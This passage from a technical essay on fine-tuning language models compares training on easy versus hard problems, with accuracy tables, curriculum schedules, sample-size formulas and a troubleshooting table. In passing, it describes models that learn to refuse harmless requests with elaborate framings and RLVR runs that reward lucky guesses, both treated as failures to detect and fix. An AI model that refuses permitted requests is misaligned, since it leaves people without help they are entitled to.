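The position *x* moves from the easiest level to the hardest during training. A larger σ mixes in more problems from neighbouring levels, and a smaller β shifts training away from the easy levels sooner. With β = σ = 0.5, the easiest level supplies 88% of the problems at the start but less than 1% a quarter of the way through. A more gradual cosine version starts the four levels, from easiest to hardest, at 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%, gives them equal shares at the midpoint, and ends with the starting shares reversed.

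The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. "Fading" is the schedule with β = σ = 0.5.

| Task | Training | Easiest level | Second | Third | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | None | 16.0% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| | Hardest level only | 0.0% | 43.9% | 16.4% | 18.1% |
| | Equal shares | 96.1% | 64.9% | 28.8% | 18.1% |
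| | One level at a time | 57.7% | 85.8% | 57.2% | 31.5% |
| | Fading | **97.9%** | **87.2%** | **70.4%** | **41.0%** |
| MATH | None | 40.1% | 27.9% | 22.7% | 17.6% |
| | Hardest level only | 82.3% | 64.7% | 53.4% | 38.2% |
| | Equal shares | **87.2%** | **72.0%** | 61.6% | 46.3% |
| | One level at a time | 86.2% | 71.5% | 62.4% | 46.7% |
| | Fading | 85.3% | 71.7% | **62.5%** | **48.7%** |

After hard-only training on Countdown, the model no longer solved any of the easiest puzzles, of which it had solved only a few before, but it improved at every other level. Perhaps it learned to expect more numbers than the easiest puzzles contain. On MATH, hard-only training improved every level, but by less than training on equal shares of each difficulty did, especially on the harder problems. By contrast, hard-only training on MATH lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 65.9% to 22.7% on the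 easiest level and from 24.1% to 7.5% on the hardest.

Easy problems therefore helped with hard ones in these runs. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) supports this with a more tightly controlled comparison of two mixtures that had the same training budget, number of difficulty levels and share of the hardest problems. The mixture that included simple problems gave substantially higher accuracy on the hard ones.

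The case for fading is weaker than it appears from the Countdown rows. Parashar's team tried three settings of σ and β and used the best for their main comparison. The other two scored 18.9% and 17.1% on the hardest Countdown level, about the same as training with equal shares. On MATH, fading raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the hardest level but lowered it by 1.9 on the easiest, so a developer with a strict minimum for accuracy on easy problems might reject it.

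In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from ordering examples by difficulty, with either SFT or reinforcement learning, across models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. They generated arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty depends on the number of reasoning steps or on the number of facts or characters involved. They then compared random order with four curricula, using the same number of updates for each.

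Mordig's strict curriculum didn't cause forgetting either. It ended on the hardest training level, yet Llama-3.2-1B still solved 98% of one-step arithmetic problems, the same as after training in random order. But on Countdown, training one level at a time scored 38 points lower on the easiest puzzles than training on equal shares of each level. The difference may be because Mordig's longer problems repeat the steps of the shorter ones, so practice on the hard level also maintains performance on the easy one.

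In SFT, a strict order can also make batches too uniform. In *Difficulty Is Not Enough*, Jiang, Han and colleagues warn that this risks forgetting, and report that ordering by difficulty alone sometimes doesn't help. They sort the data by a score that combines difficulty with expected usefulness, then sample from a window that starts with the lowest scores and widens to cover all the data. Some low-scoring examples remain in the pool until late in training.

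A developer who wants a curriculum but is worried about easy performance can add a minimum share *m* to any schedule. If the schedule gives level *k* a share of *s*, the new share is

$$s'_k=m+(1-Km)\,s_k$$

With four levels and a 5% minimum, the fading schedule above would end at 5%, 5%, 15% and 75% instead of dropping the two easiest levels almost entirely. One of Mordig's curricula keeps a larger share of easy examples. It adds a level in each phase and samples all the levels introduced so far equally, so the easiest level never falls below its share in a balanced mixture.

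### A procedure for choosing the share

None of these studies gives a ratio that a developer could copy. The best ratio depends on the model, the task and, as Liu and colleagues found, the amount of data, so a small pilot may favour an easier mixture than is best for the full run. Developers can use the following steps to find a ratio for their own case.

1. **Measure the base model.** Sample several answers to each problem, sort the problems into difficulty levels, and score the base model again on fresh samples. Keep separate problems at every level for choosing the mixture and for the final test.
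2. **Set the limits.** Before training, decide how far easy accuracy may fall, and set similar limits for answer length and refusals of harmless requests.
3. **Train on several shares.** Hard shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% are a reasonable start. Use the same number of examples and updates each time. Hard examples often have longer answers, so record the tokens too.
4. **Add a random control.** Draw a set of the same size from the unfiltered pool. If it does as well as the best mixture, selecting by difficulty has achieved nothing.
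5. **Repeat the best candidates with new seeds.** Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. With three runs of each mixture, the difference between two averages still has a standard error of 0.8 points.
6. **Choose, then confirm.** Among the mixtures that respect every limit, take the one that does best on the problems users will bring. Test it once on the problems set aside for this.

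The random control matters because filtering by difficulty usually also makes the training set smaller. When Yadav and colleagues left level 4 and 5 problems out of training, their 1.5B model's accuracy on level 4 problems rose from 24.9% to 29.0%. Without the random control, readers might have attributed this gain to the smaller set.

Some remedies need their own ratio. Safety training can start with one matched harmless prompt for each harmful prompt. In RLVR, Qin and colleagues devoted only about 2% of training prompts to reviewing solved problems. Neither figure is the best choice in every case.

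### An invented comparison

All the figures in this example are invented. A base model solves 95% of easy problems, 60% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones. The developer will accept a fall of at most one percentage point on easy problems, so the floor is 94%. In each training set, easy and medium problems split the share that isn't hard. The last column is based on the assumption that 80% of users' problems are easy, 15% medium and 5% hard.

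| Hard share in training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of the three levels | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.0% | 60% | 15% | 56.7% | 85.8% |
| 25% | **95.5%** | 66% | 22% | 61.2% | 87.4% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 69% | 28% | 64.0% | **87.8%** |
| 75% | 94.2% | 71% | 32% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
| 100% | 90.0% | **73%** | **36%** | **66.3%** | 84.8% |

Hard-only training has the highest average accuracy across the three difficulty levels, but its easy accuracy is four points below the floor. Users would also find it slightly worse than the base model, because most of their problems are easy. Of the mixtures that meet the floor, the 75% one has the highest average, but its easy accuracy is only 0.2 points above the floor. Whether that margin is meaningful depends on the size of the test.

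### How many test questions this takes

Small falls in high accuracy need large tests. Suppose a developer scores the base model and the tuned model on two independent sets of questions, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 94% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of questions for each model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.95\times0.05+0.94\times0.06)}{0.01^2}\approx 8{,}150$$

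Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this a lot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simple test for a fall in accuracy. The test ignores every question that both models get right or both get wrong. If neither model is better, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either one.

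If *f* is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and δ is the fall to be detected, their formula for the test's power gives roughly

$$n\approx\frac{f\,(1.645+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

This test uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because it checks only for a fall, not for a change in either direction. The table shows how much each choice saves.

| Questions on which the models differ | Either direction | Fall only |
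|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of questions | 8,150 | 6,400 |
| Same questions, 10% | 7,850 | 6,200 |
| Same questions, 5% | 3,900 | 3,100 |
| Same questions, 3% | 2,350 | 1,850 |
| Same questions, 2% | 1,550 | 1,250 |

Kübler and colleagues designed the test for compressed models, whose answers should stay close to the original model's. Fine-tuning may change more answers, so a developer should estimate *f* from a pilot run. Scoring the base model twice is also useful, because sampling alone changes some answers.

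Finding no significant fall in accuracy on easy questions doesn't prove that it stayed above the required minimum. With 200 easy questions, a tuned model might lose five that the base model had solved and gain three. This one-point fall is far from significant, but the true fall could plausibly be as large as 3.3 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a better approach. It sets the acceptable range in advance and tests whether the data rule out a change beyond it.

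This approach changes the choice in the invented comparison. Suppose the test has 2,000 easy questions and each tuned model differs from the base model on 60 of them. The one-sided 95% margin is then about 0.64 points. The 75% mixture's measured fall is 0.8 points, but the true fall could be 1.4, so the test can't show that it stays within the one-point limit. The 50% mixture had no measured fall, so it passes. The developer can take the 50% mixture or run a larger test of the 75% one.

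These calculations treat questions as independent. Mondorf's 990 word problems came from 99 templates with ten versions each, and a model that fails one version is more likely to fail the others. If the correlation within a template were 0.3, the test would give about as much information as 270 independent problems. Computing the uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single problems accounts for this correlation.

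*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question can also make a test much more sensitive. Comparing many mixtures makes a false result more likely, because each comparison adds another chance of one. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and corrected for multiple comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant.

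### Tracking length and refusals

Accuracy can hold steady while answers get longer or the model starts to refuse reasonable requests. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, hard-only reinforcement learning made answers longer in some cases and shorter in others, so developers should track length at each difficulty level, along with the share of answers that the token limit cuts off.

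Reporting length separately is safer than combining it with accuracy. Bounhar and colleagues use a combined score that lowers a model's accuracy according to where its average answer length falls between the shortest and longest averages of the models compared. On GSM-Plus, the model from their first training stage had 89.2% accuracy but a combined score of 4.4, because its answers were the longest in the group, averaging 2,124 tokens. The original model had almost the same accuracy but averaged 1,792 tokens, and it scored 16.7. Adding a model with even longer answers to the comparison would have raised both scores without changing either model.

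For refusals, the test needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in training, along with harmful requests to check that the model is still safe.

The table below gives the most likely cause of each symptom and the first remedy to try. Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the random control and a rerun of the base model should come before any of these remedies.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
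|---|---|---|
| Easy accuracy seems to fall, but not against a fresh score for the base model | The original easy set included lucky successes | Use the fresh score as the baseline |
| Easy accuracy falls while hard accuracy rises | Nothing in training corrects changes on easy problems | Mix in easy problems, or review solved ones |
| The model does the opposite of what it used to do on easy cases | A useful cue points the wrong way in the selected errors | Add matched cases in which the cue is right |
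| Training loss is low, but accuracy falls at every level | Too little data for its difficulty, or unfamiliar wording in the targets | Use easier examples, or the model's own correct answers |
| The model fits the hard training set but doesn't improve on new hard problems | Wrong labels among the selected failures | Audit the labels, starting with the highest losses |
| Most groups of rollouts earn no reward | Problems are too hard for the model | Add hints, easier versions or medium problems |
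| Answers suddenly become much shorter or longer during RLVR | Rewards for lucky guesses, or a token limit | Read the successful rollouts and check how many answers the limit cuts off |
| The model refuses harmless requests with elaborate framings | Every such framing in training came with a refusal | Add harmless requests with the same framings |
| Clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises | The objective counts only altered inputs | Add a loss on clean inputs, or give it more weight |
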